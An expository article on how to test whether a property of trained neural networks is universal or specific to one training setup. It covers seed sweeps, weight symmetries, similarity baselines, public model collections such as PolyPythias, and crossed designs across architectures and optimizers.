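# How to test whether a property of neural networks is universal or specific to one training setup

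## What is claimed when a network property is called universal

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how wrong its outputs are and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies how the finished network should get from input to output. Researchers who examine trained networks sometimes find orderly structure, such as a part of an image classifier that responds to curves, or a part of a language model in which the numbers from 0 to 999 form a pattern that repeats every ten. Most such findings come from one or a few networks. Roughly, a property is universal if other networks have it too, and setup-specific if it depends on the details of training. A more precise definition requires some vocabulary and some decisions about what would count.

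### Layers, runs and representations

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Each number in the new list is computed by one unit (or "neuron"), which multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds them up and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A unit's output for a given input is its activation. Width is the number of units in a layer, depth is the number of layers, and the architecture is the overall plan of layers, units and connections.

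The optimizer is the rule that turns a measured error into a change in the weights; builders of language models use AdamW and Muon, among others. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, its data, its task (the error that training is meant to reduce) and its learning rule, which takes in the starting weights and settings such as the step size. A random number generator produces the starting weights and the order of the examples, and a single number, the seed, fixes those random choices. All of this makes up the training setup, and a run is one network trained once from one setup. Two runs that differ only in their seed are about as closely related as separately trained networks can be.

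To compare what happens inside two runs, researchers pick $n$ inputs and one layer with $d$ units, feed in the inputs one at a time and record the layer's activations. The result is a matrix with $n$ rows, one per input, and $d$ columns, which is called the layer's representation of those inputs. Suppose the inputs are the integers from 0 to 999 and the layer is a language model's embedding, the first layer, a table that gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own list of $d$ numbers. The representation then has 1,000 rows, and the row for the integer $k$ is the vector $e(k)$ that the model uses for that number. Choosing a different layer or different inputs would change the matrix and could also change whether two models appear to agree.

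### The four parts of a universality claim

A universality claim such as "networks trained on text represent numbers periodically" is true or false only once four things are specified: the property, the range of training setups over which it should recur, the criterion for deciding that two networks share it, and a null baseline, meaning the score the method gives when there is no real correspondence to find. A universal property recurs across the stated range, under the stated criterion, more often than the baseline predicts.

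Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, supply the evidence for the sentence and also most of the trouble with it. They treat the rows $e(0), e(1), \dots, e(999)$ as a signal and take its Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into repeating waves. The strength of the wave that repeats every $T$ numbers is

$$P(T) = \frac{1}{1000}\left(\Big\|\sum_{n=0}^{999} \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big)\,e(n)\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\sum_{n=0}^{999} \sin\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi n}{T}\big)\,e(n)\Big\|^2\right).$$

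A peak in $P$ at period $T$ means that the embeddings contain something that repeats every $T$ numbers. Every text-trained model examined had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. These models ranged from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3 and included word embeddings that predate chatbots. The property looks as universal as any in the field if the criterion is a visible peak and the range is models trained on natural text.

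This no longer holds under a stricter criterion, which is whether a linear probe, a simple classifier given only $e(n)$, can predict the last digit of $n$. Fu and colleagues score the probe with Cohen's $\kappa$, scaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 100. They trained three networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text. The Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, scored 85. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design that reads text while updating a running memory, scored 78. An LSTM, a recurrent design from 1997, stayed at chance, although its period-10 peak was larger than the Transformer's. A peak shows that the *average* embedding of numbers ending in 3 differs from the average for numbers ending in 4. For the probe to succeed, the embeddings in each group must also be clustered tightly enough that the groups don't overlap, and in the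 LSTM they were not.

The probe could fairly be described as testing a different property, "separates numbers by last digit" rather than "has a component of period ten", with the criterion unchanged. The distinction between property and criterion is not sharp, and where one draws it matters little as long as the claim specifies both. Asking about another period changes the property more clearly. Even in the Transformer, probes for the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance, so "periodic" cannot mean periodic in general.

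A universal claim also has a range, the set of networks it covers. Suppose that range includes networks trained from scratch only on addition. When every operand and answer fit in a single token, Fu and colleagues found that the learned representation varied with the optimizer and the seed, and that last-digit probes stayed near chance. They ran only two seeds per optimizer in this setting, which would be weak support for a universal claim but is enough to refute one that covers these networks.

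The range of networks a claim covers is hard to state because nobody has a list of all possible networks to sample from. Trott, in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), compares interpretability researchers to psychologists who study a few people to learn about people in general. Psychologists know roughly which population they mean, but a researcher who finds a mechanism in GPT-2 often hasn't stated one, and so has no grounds for saying which other models should share the mechanism.

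The null baseline weakens the original sentence the most. Fu and colleagues counted how often each number occurs in the training text and applied the same Fourier transform to those counts, without using a network. The same peaks appeared at 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. The peaks are real and recur everywhere, but they are poor evidence that networks have learned anything about arithmetic, because the word counts alone produce them. The probe result passes this test, because a probe given only the counts performs at chance.

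The more specific claim is that transformers and some recurrent networks, trained on ordinary text, arrange their number embeddings so that a linear classifier can read off the last digit far better than word frequencies would allow. Unlike the claim it replaces, this one gives a reader some idea of which untested networks are likely to have the property.

### Four levels at which networks can agree

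The criterion for universality depends largely on the level at which networks are compared. Two language models might agree in their outputs, both completing "7 + 5 =" with 12. They might agree in the geometry of their representations, so that if 40 lies closer to 50 than to 47 in one model, it also does in the other. They might share individual features, such as a unit or a direction in activation space that responds to numbers ending in 5. Or they might share an algorithm, carried out by a circuit, which is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

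When two networks match at one level, that is weak evidence that they match at the next. Outputs are the easiest to compare, and Simon and colleagues describe image generators with two quite different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. But according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), measures that compare outputs and measures that compare internal activations each give only a partial view. The geometry of the activations can match even when no single unit in one network has a counterpart in the other, because rotating a set of activations can change every unit's values without changing the distances between points. Networks with matching features may also use them in different computations.

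Even "the same circuit" is ambiguous. Trott lists five things it could mean: the components perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, sit at the same place in the network, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. A small test shows that a circuit can be consistent across seeds in one of these senses and less so in another. Trott followed attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that move information between tokens) that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds of each of four small models. The heads emerged at nearly the same time in every seed, after about a thousand training steps, but their positions in the network were much less consistent.

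A blog essay on this literature, *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, argues that most of its disputes are over which level counts as "the same" and few are over facts. This is partly right, but the number example suggests that factual disputes are more common than the essay claims. Two people can agree on the level and still disagree about the result because one of them did not check the word counts.

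### Why the weights themselves cannot be compared

Subtracting one network's weights from another's is not a reliable way to compare them, because the weights can differ even when both networks compute exactly the same function.

Consider a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The network's two units have incoming weights $(1, -1)$ and outgoing weights $(2, 3)$. Listing the units in the other order changes the incoming weights to $(-1, 1)$ and the outgoing weights to $(3, 2)$, but the sum, and so the function, stays the same. The two networks compute the same function, yet each incoming weight in one is the negative of the corresponding weight in the other. Averaging the weights of the two networks gives incoming weights of $(0, 0)$ and an output of zero for every input.

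The general form, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) set out in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, is short. For a layer pair $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, and any permutation matrix $P$ (one that only reorders entries),

$$W_2 P^{-1}\,\sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x).$$

Ten units in a hidden layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. For a thousand units, the number of orderings has more than 2,500 digits, and each hidden layer can be reordered independently. With random starting weights, training favors no particular ordering, so two seeds will almost never produce the same one. In ReLU networks, the output also stays the same if a unit's incoming weights and bias (its constant term) are multiplied by a positive number $\alpha$ and its outgoing weights are divided by $\alpha$.

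Transformers go beyond reordering. Their layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector $x$ that each layer reads from and adds its result to. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection, which leaves lengths and angles alone and satisfies $Q^\top Q = I$. Following the derivation in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), write one block as $F(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$. Replace $W_{\text{in}}$ by $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ by $QW_{\text{out}}$, and feed the new block the rotated vector $Qx$:

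$$F'(Qx) = Q W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}} Q^\top Q x) = Q\,F(x).$$

The rotation cancels before the nonlinear step and returns after it. Adding the result to the stream gives $Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))$, which is the old stream, rotated. *ARO* (2026) explains that for the whole model to compute the same function, the same rotation has to go into every matrix that touches the stream, from the embeddings to the final output layer. Transformers also rescale the stream between blocks, and the rotation must not affect this rescaling. RMSNorm meets this condition because it only divides by the vector's overall size. LayerNorm doesn't, because it also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out one direction, but one can rewrite a LayerNorm model as an equivalent RMSNorm model and rotate that.

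So the 17th coordinate of the residual stream may not represent the same thing in two models, or anything in particular in one. Each hidden unit inside a block does have its own identity, because the nonlinear step acts on each unit separately, though the order of the units is arbitrary.

In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the difference between real training runs is relabelling of this sort. They searched for the reorderings and rotations that bring one trained model closest to another, then moved in a straight line from the first set of weights to the second and measured the error along the way. Between unaligned networks the error typically rises in the middle, much as the averaged toy network above was useless. After alignment, there was little or no such rise between independently trained GPT-2 models, or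 between independently trained image Transformers, so much of the apparent distance was due to relabelling. However, a search with this much freedom will improve the fit between almost any two networks, and a small rise in error shows that two solutions are compatible without showing what they share. Most comparisons avoid the problem by comparing representations instead of weights, with similarity measures that rotations don't affect.

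### A short history of the question

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this question in an early experiment, reported in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and all four reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose activations over the same images correlated with it most strongly. The share of units with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer and 92% in the fourth. A different cut-off would change both figures but is unlikely to make the two layers look alike.

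Li and colleagues got a better match in the early layers when they used several units in one network, fewer than five on average, to predict each unit in the other. They concluded that networks learn common low-dimensional subspaces but divide them among units differently. The prediction worked poorly in the deeper layers, for reasons they could not fully explain.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) made the bolder claim in their essay *Zoom In*, after spending thousands of hours examining individual units of an image classifier. The last of the essay's three "speculative claims", universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that four well-known image networks all had units that detect curves and units that detect a boundary between coarse and fine texture. They also recognised that correlations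 like those of 2015 could not settle the question, because a fur detector and a dog detector will fire on many of the same pictures without being the same feature. Proper support, in their view, would require characterising several features thoroughly, finding the same features in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

Olah and colleagues argued that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile and consult something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed, they wrote, researchers would have to study a few socially important models and hope that new models did not replace them every year.

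Six years later, Simon and colleagues cited reports of similar representations across seeds, widths, architectures, training objectives and even between image models and text models. They still listed the matter among their ten open problems, asking "in what sense" large models trained differently learn similar representations. They see the central difficulty as methodological. Different measures of similarity capture different aspects of representations, at least one recent study finds that the apparent convergence depends on the measure used, and nobody yet knows the largest range of training setups over which it holds.

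## Repeating one training run with different random seeds

The narrowest test of whether a property recurs is to repeat a single training setup, changing only the random seed. If the property appears in some runs but not others, it depends on chance events in training, and any claim that it appears in every network across a wider range of setups that includes this one is false. Finding the property in every run is much weaker evidence for such a claim than a failure is against it. Still, the test needs no new theory or code, only the computing time to train the same network again.

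### What a seed changes

The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. It often also controls dropout, which switches off a random subset of units at each step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one of them.

A program can give each source of randomness its own generator and seed, so a researcher can vary the initial weights while holding the data order fixed, or the reverse. It is easy to miss one of the sources. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that read images and text, the seed setting controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling. All three runs in each group used the examples in the same order, so the reported spread doesn't include variation from data order, as stated in the paper.

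A similar error in a public release of language models did more damage. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a set of models meant to differ only in their initial weights had not used different initialization seeds, and they had to train two replacements. Two months earlier, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) had compared variants from the same release and suggested that its results were somewhat more sensitive to data order than to initial weights. If it used the faulty models, the close agreement between them is not evidence about the effect of initialization. Comparing the models' weights before the first training step takes little compute and would catch this error.

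Varying only the initial weights or only the data order produces most of the spread seen when both vary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models of 300 million parameters under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the final loss (the error on text) was 0.0082 with both factors varied, 0.0076 with only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 with only the data order varied. If the two factors acted independently, their variances would add, and varying both would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0076^2 + 0.0072^2} \approx 0.0105$. Five runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a third, so this difference alone is weak evidence that the factors aren't independent. But *The FID Lottery* (2026) also found less spread than independence predicts, this time in an image generator. The separate effects of initial weights, data order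 and the random noise used in training would have combined to give a spread of 0.50 in an image-quality score, but the observed spread was 0.44.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained pairs of networks that started out identical except for one weight in the first layer, which they shifted by the smallest amount that 32-bit numbers allow. The trained networks differed about as much as networks trained with any other source of randomness. Training may magnify every small difference until it reaches roughly the same size, which would explain why the source of the difference hardly matters.

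This also makes it hard to repeat a run exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store 100,000,001 exactly, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order can change from one execution to the next. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) examines the software settings that force a fixed order. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), such settings work within one type of processor but not between types, because different chips divide the work differently.

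The effect of rounding differences seems to vary. *The FID Lottery* retrained its image generator 24 times with every seed fixed, and the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.047, about a ninth of the full spread. Rounding differences in that setup did not grow the way Summers and Dinneen's single-bit change did, and it isn't clear why.

Runs can also be compared on properties other than loss and image quality. Tang and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a teacher model fine-tuned to favour some animal writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists comes to favour the same animal. They used small models from Pythia, a family of public language models. When teacher and student had the same initial weights but different data orders, 47% of students favoured the animal more than any control student did. With the same data order and different initial weights,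 the figure was 16%, about the same as when both differed (19%). So the effects of initial weights can persist through training on 300 billion tokens, even though initial weights affect the loss no more than data order does. In a second family, OLMo, sharing initial weights gave no such advantage.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a researcher has a yes-or-no criterion for a property, trains $n$ networks that differ only in seed and finds the property in all of them. Let $q$ be the share of all possible seeds that would produce a network without it. The chance of seeing no exception in $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. The largest $q$ that still gives this result at least a 5% chance is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

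$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten runs, $0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.741$, so the bound is about 26%. Ten successes out of ten are therefore compatible with a quarter of all runs lacking the property.

| Runs, all with the property | Upper bound on the share lacking it |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

If only nine of the ten runs show the property, the bound rises to 39%. The calculation also assumes that the researcher fixed the criterion before looking at the results, and it ignores the null baseline. If the criterion is so loose that an untrained network meets it, all ten runs will meet it too.

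Under these bounds, the usual three or five networks give only weak evidence that a property appears reliably across seeds, though they can still refute a claim that it always appears if one of them lacks it.

### Why an average over seeds can mislead

Many properties come in degrees, and researchers often report their mean and standard deviation over seeds. This works if the runs cluster around one value, but sometimes they form separate groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the mean didn't describe a typical run, because one group of runs mostly failed and the other had learned a method that also worked on longer numbers.

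Zhao and colleagues then ran a more realistic test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a released language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced the final attention layer and output layer of each with new random weights, and continued training the copies on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The split remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so pass-or-fail scoring did not cause it. When questions made up more than 20% of the mix, all 80 copies performed at around the guessing level or better. The copies shared nearly all of their starting weights, so complete pretraining runs can probably diverge more than these did.

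A plot with one dot per run makes such a split easy to see if there are enough runs. If each run has a one-in-five chance of landing in the smaller group, five seeds will miss that group about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). With so few seeds, a gradual change in the odds of success could also look like a jump between one network size and the next.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes four training runs of one small language model with different seeds. In all four, the tokens formed much the same overall shape, including a fin-like group. Tokens broke away from the main body as the fin formed in only two of the runs. The four seeds therefore support the claim that the fin appears in every run, but not the claim that it always forms in this way.

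### Public collections of repeated runs

Few research groups can afford to pretrain a language model ten times, so most work on the question relies on a few public collections of trained models. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 runs of BERT, an early Transformer language model from Google. Thousands of papers had studied BERT, mostly through a single released copy. Sellam and colleagues pointed out that a finding about that copy need not hold for the training procedure that produced it. The original BERT usually scored within the range of the 25 new runs, but it beat all of them on one benchmark and fell below them on another. Small differences in training may partly explain these exceptions.

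They also supplied a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for results that depend on both the seeds and the test examples a researcher has. It separately draws seeds and test examples at random from those available, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average. Repeating this many times shows how much the average would vary with other seeds and examples. Testing one network on a million examples removes only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of examples.

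The main collection for current work is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds nine seeds to the original Pythia run at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. That makes 50 runs, each with 154 saved checkpoints. The seed changes the initial weights and the order of the documents. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed also produces sequences that appear in no other run. At 160 million parameters, the release also includes runs meant to vary one factor at a time, among them the faulty ones that Tang and colleagues identified.

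At each size, the runs generally reached similar accuracy and learned at similar times, but they often answered individual questions differently. On two science benchmarks, agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's $\kappa$ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7, and van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs were then giving the same wrong default answer. High agreement can therefore mean that the networks have not yet learned much.

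In two of the ten largest runs, seeds 3 and 4, the loss spiked during training and the final accuracy fell well below that of the rest. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) also found that these two models' word probabilities were far from those of the other seeds, and left both models out of its main comparison. Excluding them is reasonable if the claim concerns networks that trained successfully and the paper states the rule for exclusion. But if the claim is about what this setup produces, the two failed runs are relevant evidence.

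### Neurons and attention heads across seeds

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues asked how many neurons have a counterpart in all the other runs. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens of text in five GPT-2 models that differed only in seed. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four.

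The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will look fairly good by luck alone, so they needed a baseline. They mixed each layer's neurons together with a random matrix that acts roughly as a rotation, which leaves no single neuron intact, and searched again among the mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is the difference between the two searches, averaged over the four other models $m$:

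$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold for which they claimed no deeper justification. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, a little over 1%. The share was 1.26% in a Pythia model and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

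Averaging over four models could have obscured cases where a neuron had a very close match in one model and none in another. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this and found that a neuron's best correlation varied little from model to model. The neurons that passed were also unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to one particular word or to the previous token, and 18 of the 26 letters of the English alphabet each have at least one neuron that responds to them. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that more than 80% of universal neurons stay universal from one stage of training to the next, and that disabling them clearly harms the model's predictions.

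The baseline removes any similarity that survives a rotation, including any shared geometry, so the 1% is not the share of everything the networks have in common. The similarity found also depends on the criterion. When Gurnee and colleagues looked at how neurons affect the output, all five seeds showed the same pattern. Neurons that raise the probability of a related set of words become more common through the second half of the network, and neurons that lower such probabilities outnumber them near the very end.

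Attention heads give a similarly mixed result. The small models in which Trott followed previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads, were the nine added PolyPythias seeds at four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when it processes token $i$, the score of a head on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1).$$

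He computed this at 16 points in training, on sentences from ten English stories, and tracked the highest-scoring head in each run. A single curve that depends only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all seeds and sizes. The larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their highest-scoring heads gave more of their attention to the previous token.

In the smallest model, though, the heads tended to appear in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. This finding about position is less robust than the one about timing, because it changed when Trott tried another reasonable score and the timing finding did not. Trott defines these heads by where they attend, and whether they perform the same function in each network remains untested.

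The curves of two same-size models trained with different seeds have an average correlation of 0.99, which suggests that their timing agrees, but there is no null baseline to compare this with. Any two quantities that start low and rise at about the same step will correlate strongly, and van der Wal and colleagues found that nearly everything they measured in these models began to change around step 1,000.

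### Runs with equal loss and different representations

A seed sweep can only find differences in what the researcher measures. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that most benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied strongly between seeds, even with the data order fixed, while perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) stayed fairly stable. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that initial weights and data order did not affect accuracy on familiar kinds of input, but both affected behaviour on unfamiliar kinds to about the same degree.

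Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, traced such a difference to the networks' internal representations. They pretrained a small Transformer 278 times, changing only the initial weights and the data order. The training text consisted of statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code number, so a network could learn a map only from these statements. They then fine-tuned each network (trained it further) on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities came either from the Americas or from the rest of the world. The test examples mixed the two groups.

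The final pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 62 of the 278 runs scored above 0.205, the level that Yang and Park took as evidence of a map joining the two groups, and only 15 reached 0.30. A study with ten seeds would have had a better than even chance of including no run that reached 0.30. The median run scored 0.89 on unmixed questions, so accuracy on those questions was of little use for predicting poor results on the mixed test.

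They also checked whether the difference arose in pretraining or in fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned seven of the networks 14 times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. With 43 randomly chosen networks, it accounted for 74%. They then crossed the initial weights of ten runs with the data orders of the same ten. A run's score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights. A good score apparently depended on the combination of initial weights and data order, not on the initial weights alone.

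To show that the representation was responsible, the researchers changed it directly by training two poor networks to imitate the fifth-layer activations of a good one, first on ordinary pretraining text and then throughout fine-tuning. The two networks' scores rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good network's outputs instead made the outputs more alike but didn't improve the scores. This is a strong result because it separates similarity in activations from similarity in outputs and shows that the ability depended on the activations.

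No one yet knows what distinguishes a good representation. None of the simple geometric summaries that Yang and Park tried correlated above 0.16 with the final score. The setting is also artificial, although part of the result carried over to real language models. On a task that required combining two learned facts, the ten seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model scored between 0.21 and 0.32 after fine-tuning. Training the weakest seed to imitate the tenth layer of a strong one raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40, compared with 0.26 for a control that held the network close to its own earlier activations. At 410 million parameters, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, but those ten seeds include the two whose training went wrong, which may account for some of the range.

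### What agreement across seeds leaves open

Runs that differ only in seed share their architecture, data, optimizer and training schedule, and any of these could be the reason they agree. In the Pythia models, for example, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, rises during a warm-up phase that ends at around step 2,000, and the representations change fastest at about that time. Trott's heads emerge between roughly steps 500 and 2,000. They might emerge after the same amount of text under any schedule, or the warm-up might determine when they emerge. Running more seeds cannot distinguish between these explanations, because every run has the same warm-up.

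In one version of their experiment, Yang and Park removed from the pretraining text every statement that related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. The networks formed two separate maps, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs scored above 0.205 on the mixed test. Yang and Park put the 95% upper bound on the share of exceptions at 10%. That bound is too low, because 25 of the runs came from five pretrained networks, each fine-tuned five times, and runs that share a pretrained network are far from independent. Counting pretrained networks instead gives a bound between 26% and 45%, depending on how many additional pretrained networks the other five runs used.

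Even so, the failure occurred with every seed tested, and the data caused it. When the cross-group statements were left in the training text, the same architecture and optimizer produced 62 networks that passed the threshold. A researcher with only the restricted text could have kept adding seeds without learning this.

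## Changing width, architecture, optimizer and data one at a time

To find out which parts of a training setup a property depends on, a researcher has to change them. In the simplest design, called one-factor, the researcher changes one part of a baseline setup, retrains and compares the results. Yang and Park did this when they removed the statements linking the two groups of cities and changed nothing else. If a property survives such a change, a universality claim can cover both values of that factor, but strictly only at the baseline values of all the other factors. A crossed, or factorial, design removes this restriction by training a network for each combination of the chosen values.

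### Interactions between factors

Fu and colleagues used a crossed design in their number-embedding study. They trained three architectures with each of two optimizers on the same text, then measured how well a linear probe could predict a number's last digit from its embedding. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet are recent recurrent architectures. The scores are Cohen's $\kappa$ in percent, so 0 is chance.

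| Architecture | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |

Suppose someone had started from the Transformer with AdamW and changed one factor at a time. Switching to Muon would have raised the score by 13.3 points and switching to Mamba-2 by 8.0, so one might expect the two changes together to give 93.4. The actual score was 76.7. The shortfall is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. It equals the optimizer's effect in Mamba-2 minus its effect in the Transformer:

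$$(76.7 - 80.1) - (85.4 - 72.1) = -16.7.$$

The ranking of architectures also changes with the optimizer. Mamba-2 scores highest with AdamW and lowest with Muon, so we can't say which architecture gives the most readable last digits without naming the optimizer.

Some of this may be noise. Each score is an average over three seeds and ten train-test splits of the numbers, but it is unclear whether the seeds refer to separately pretrained networks or only to repeated fits of the probe. Another pretraining seed might well erase Mamba-2's 3.4-point drop, though the interaction as a whole is much larger than that drop.

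An interaction can also hide an effect completely. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, trained two image classifiers with every combination of two optimizers and two image datasets. The classifiers were ResNet-18, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the image, and ViT-B/16, a Transformer that treats patches of the image as tokens. The optimizers were SGD, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient (the measured effect of that weight on the error), and Adam, which also rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. They tracked each layer over 4,000 passes through the data using CKA, a similarity measure between 0 and 1 that doesn't change when a layer's representation is rotated.

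By the end of training, the first layer of the ResNet trained with Adam was more like that of an untrained network than it had been when the ResNet did best on new images. This did not happen in the ResNet trained with SGD, or in the ViT with either optimizer. A researcher who began with the ViT and SGD and changed one factor at a time would have tried the ResNet with SGD and the ViT with Adam, not seen the effect in either, and concluded that neither factor mattered.

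Sharon and Dar then tested whether the phenomenon depends on how Adam rescales its steps. Adam divides each step by the recent gradient size plus a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. When they raised the constant to 0.01, which in effect switches the rescaling off, the phenomenon disappeared. It was also absent from two narrower ResNets, but they varied width only with Adam and with a fifth of the training labels deliberately wrong, so they did not test whether the effect of width depends on the optimizer. Their second similarity measure, which compares how probes of the layer divide up the space of possible images, suggested that the return towards the untrained state was temporary. Each of their similarity maps follows a single run, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

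Testing every combination of factors is rarely feasible. With six factors at two values each, changing one factor at a time requires seven setups, while testing every combination requires 64. With ten seeds per setup, that is 70 runs versus 640. A practical compromise is to test all combinations of the two or three factors most likely to interact and report the fixed values of the others.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

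A comparison between a narrow and a wide network looks like a one-factor change, but a learning rate that suits one width can be badly wrong at another. A toy network shows why. Take one input $x$, $n$ hidden units and no nonlinearity, so that $f(x) = V^\top U x$. Under the standard parametrization, the usual rule for choosing starting weights and learning rates, the entries of $U$ start with variance 1 and those of $V$ with variance $1/n$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ turns $V$ into $V + \eta\theta U$ and $U$ into $U + \eta\theta V$, where the number $\theta$ depends on the example and the error. The new output is

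$$\big(V^\top U + \eta\theta\,(U^\top U + V^\top V) + \eta^2\theta^2\,U^\top V\big)\,x.$$

The term $U^\top U$ is a sum of $n$ squares that average 1, so it is roughly $n$. A learning rate that moves the output by the right amount at width 256 therefore moves it about 32 times too far at width 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which gives this example, reports that the best learning rate for a real image classifier with two hidden layers changed by only about a factor of ten between those widths. At the best rate for width 256, the network of width 8,192 trained very badly or not at all.

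*Tensor Programs V* fixes this with the maximal-update parametrization, or μP, which scales the initialization and learning rates so that a step has about the same effect at every width. In the toy network, the entries of $V$ start with variance $1/n^2$, the learning rate for $V$ is $\eta/n$ and the learning rate for $U$ is $\eta n$. The middle term becomes $\eta\theta\,(U^\top U/n + nV^\top V)$, and both parts of the bracket are close to 1 whatever $n$ is. Similar rules exist for each kind of layer in a deep network. With them, the best learning rate at width 128 was still the best at width 8,192.

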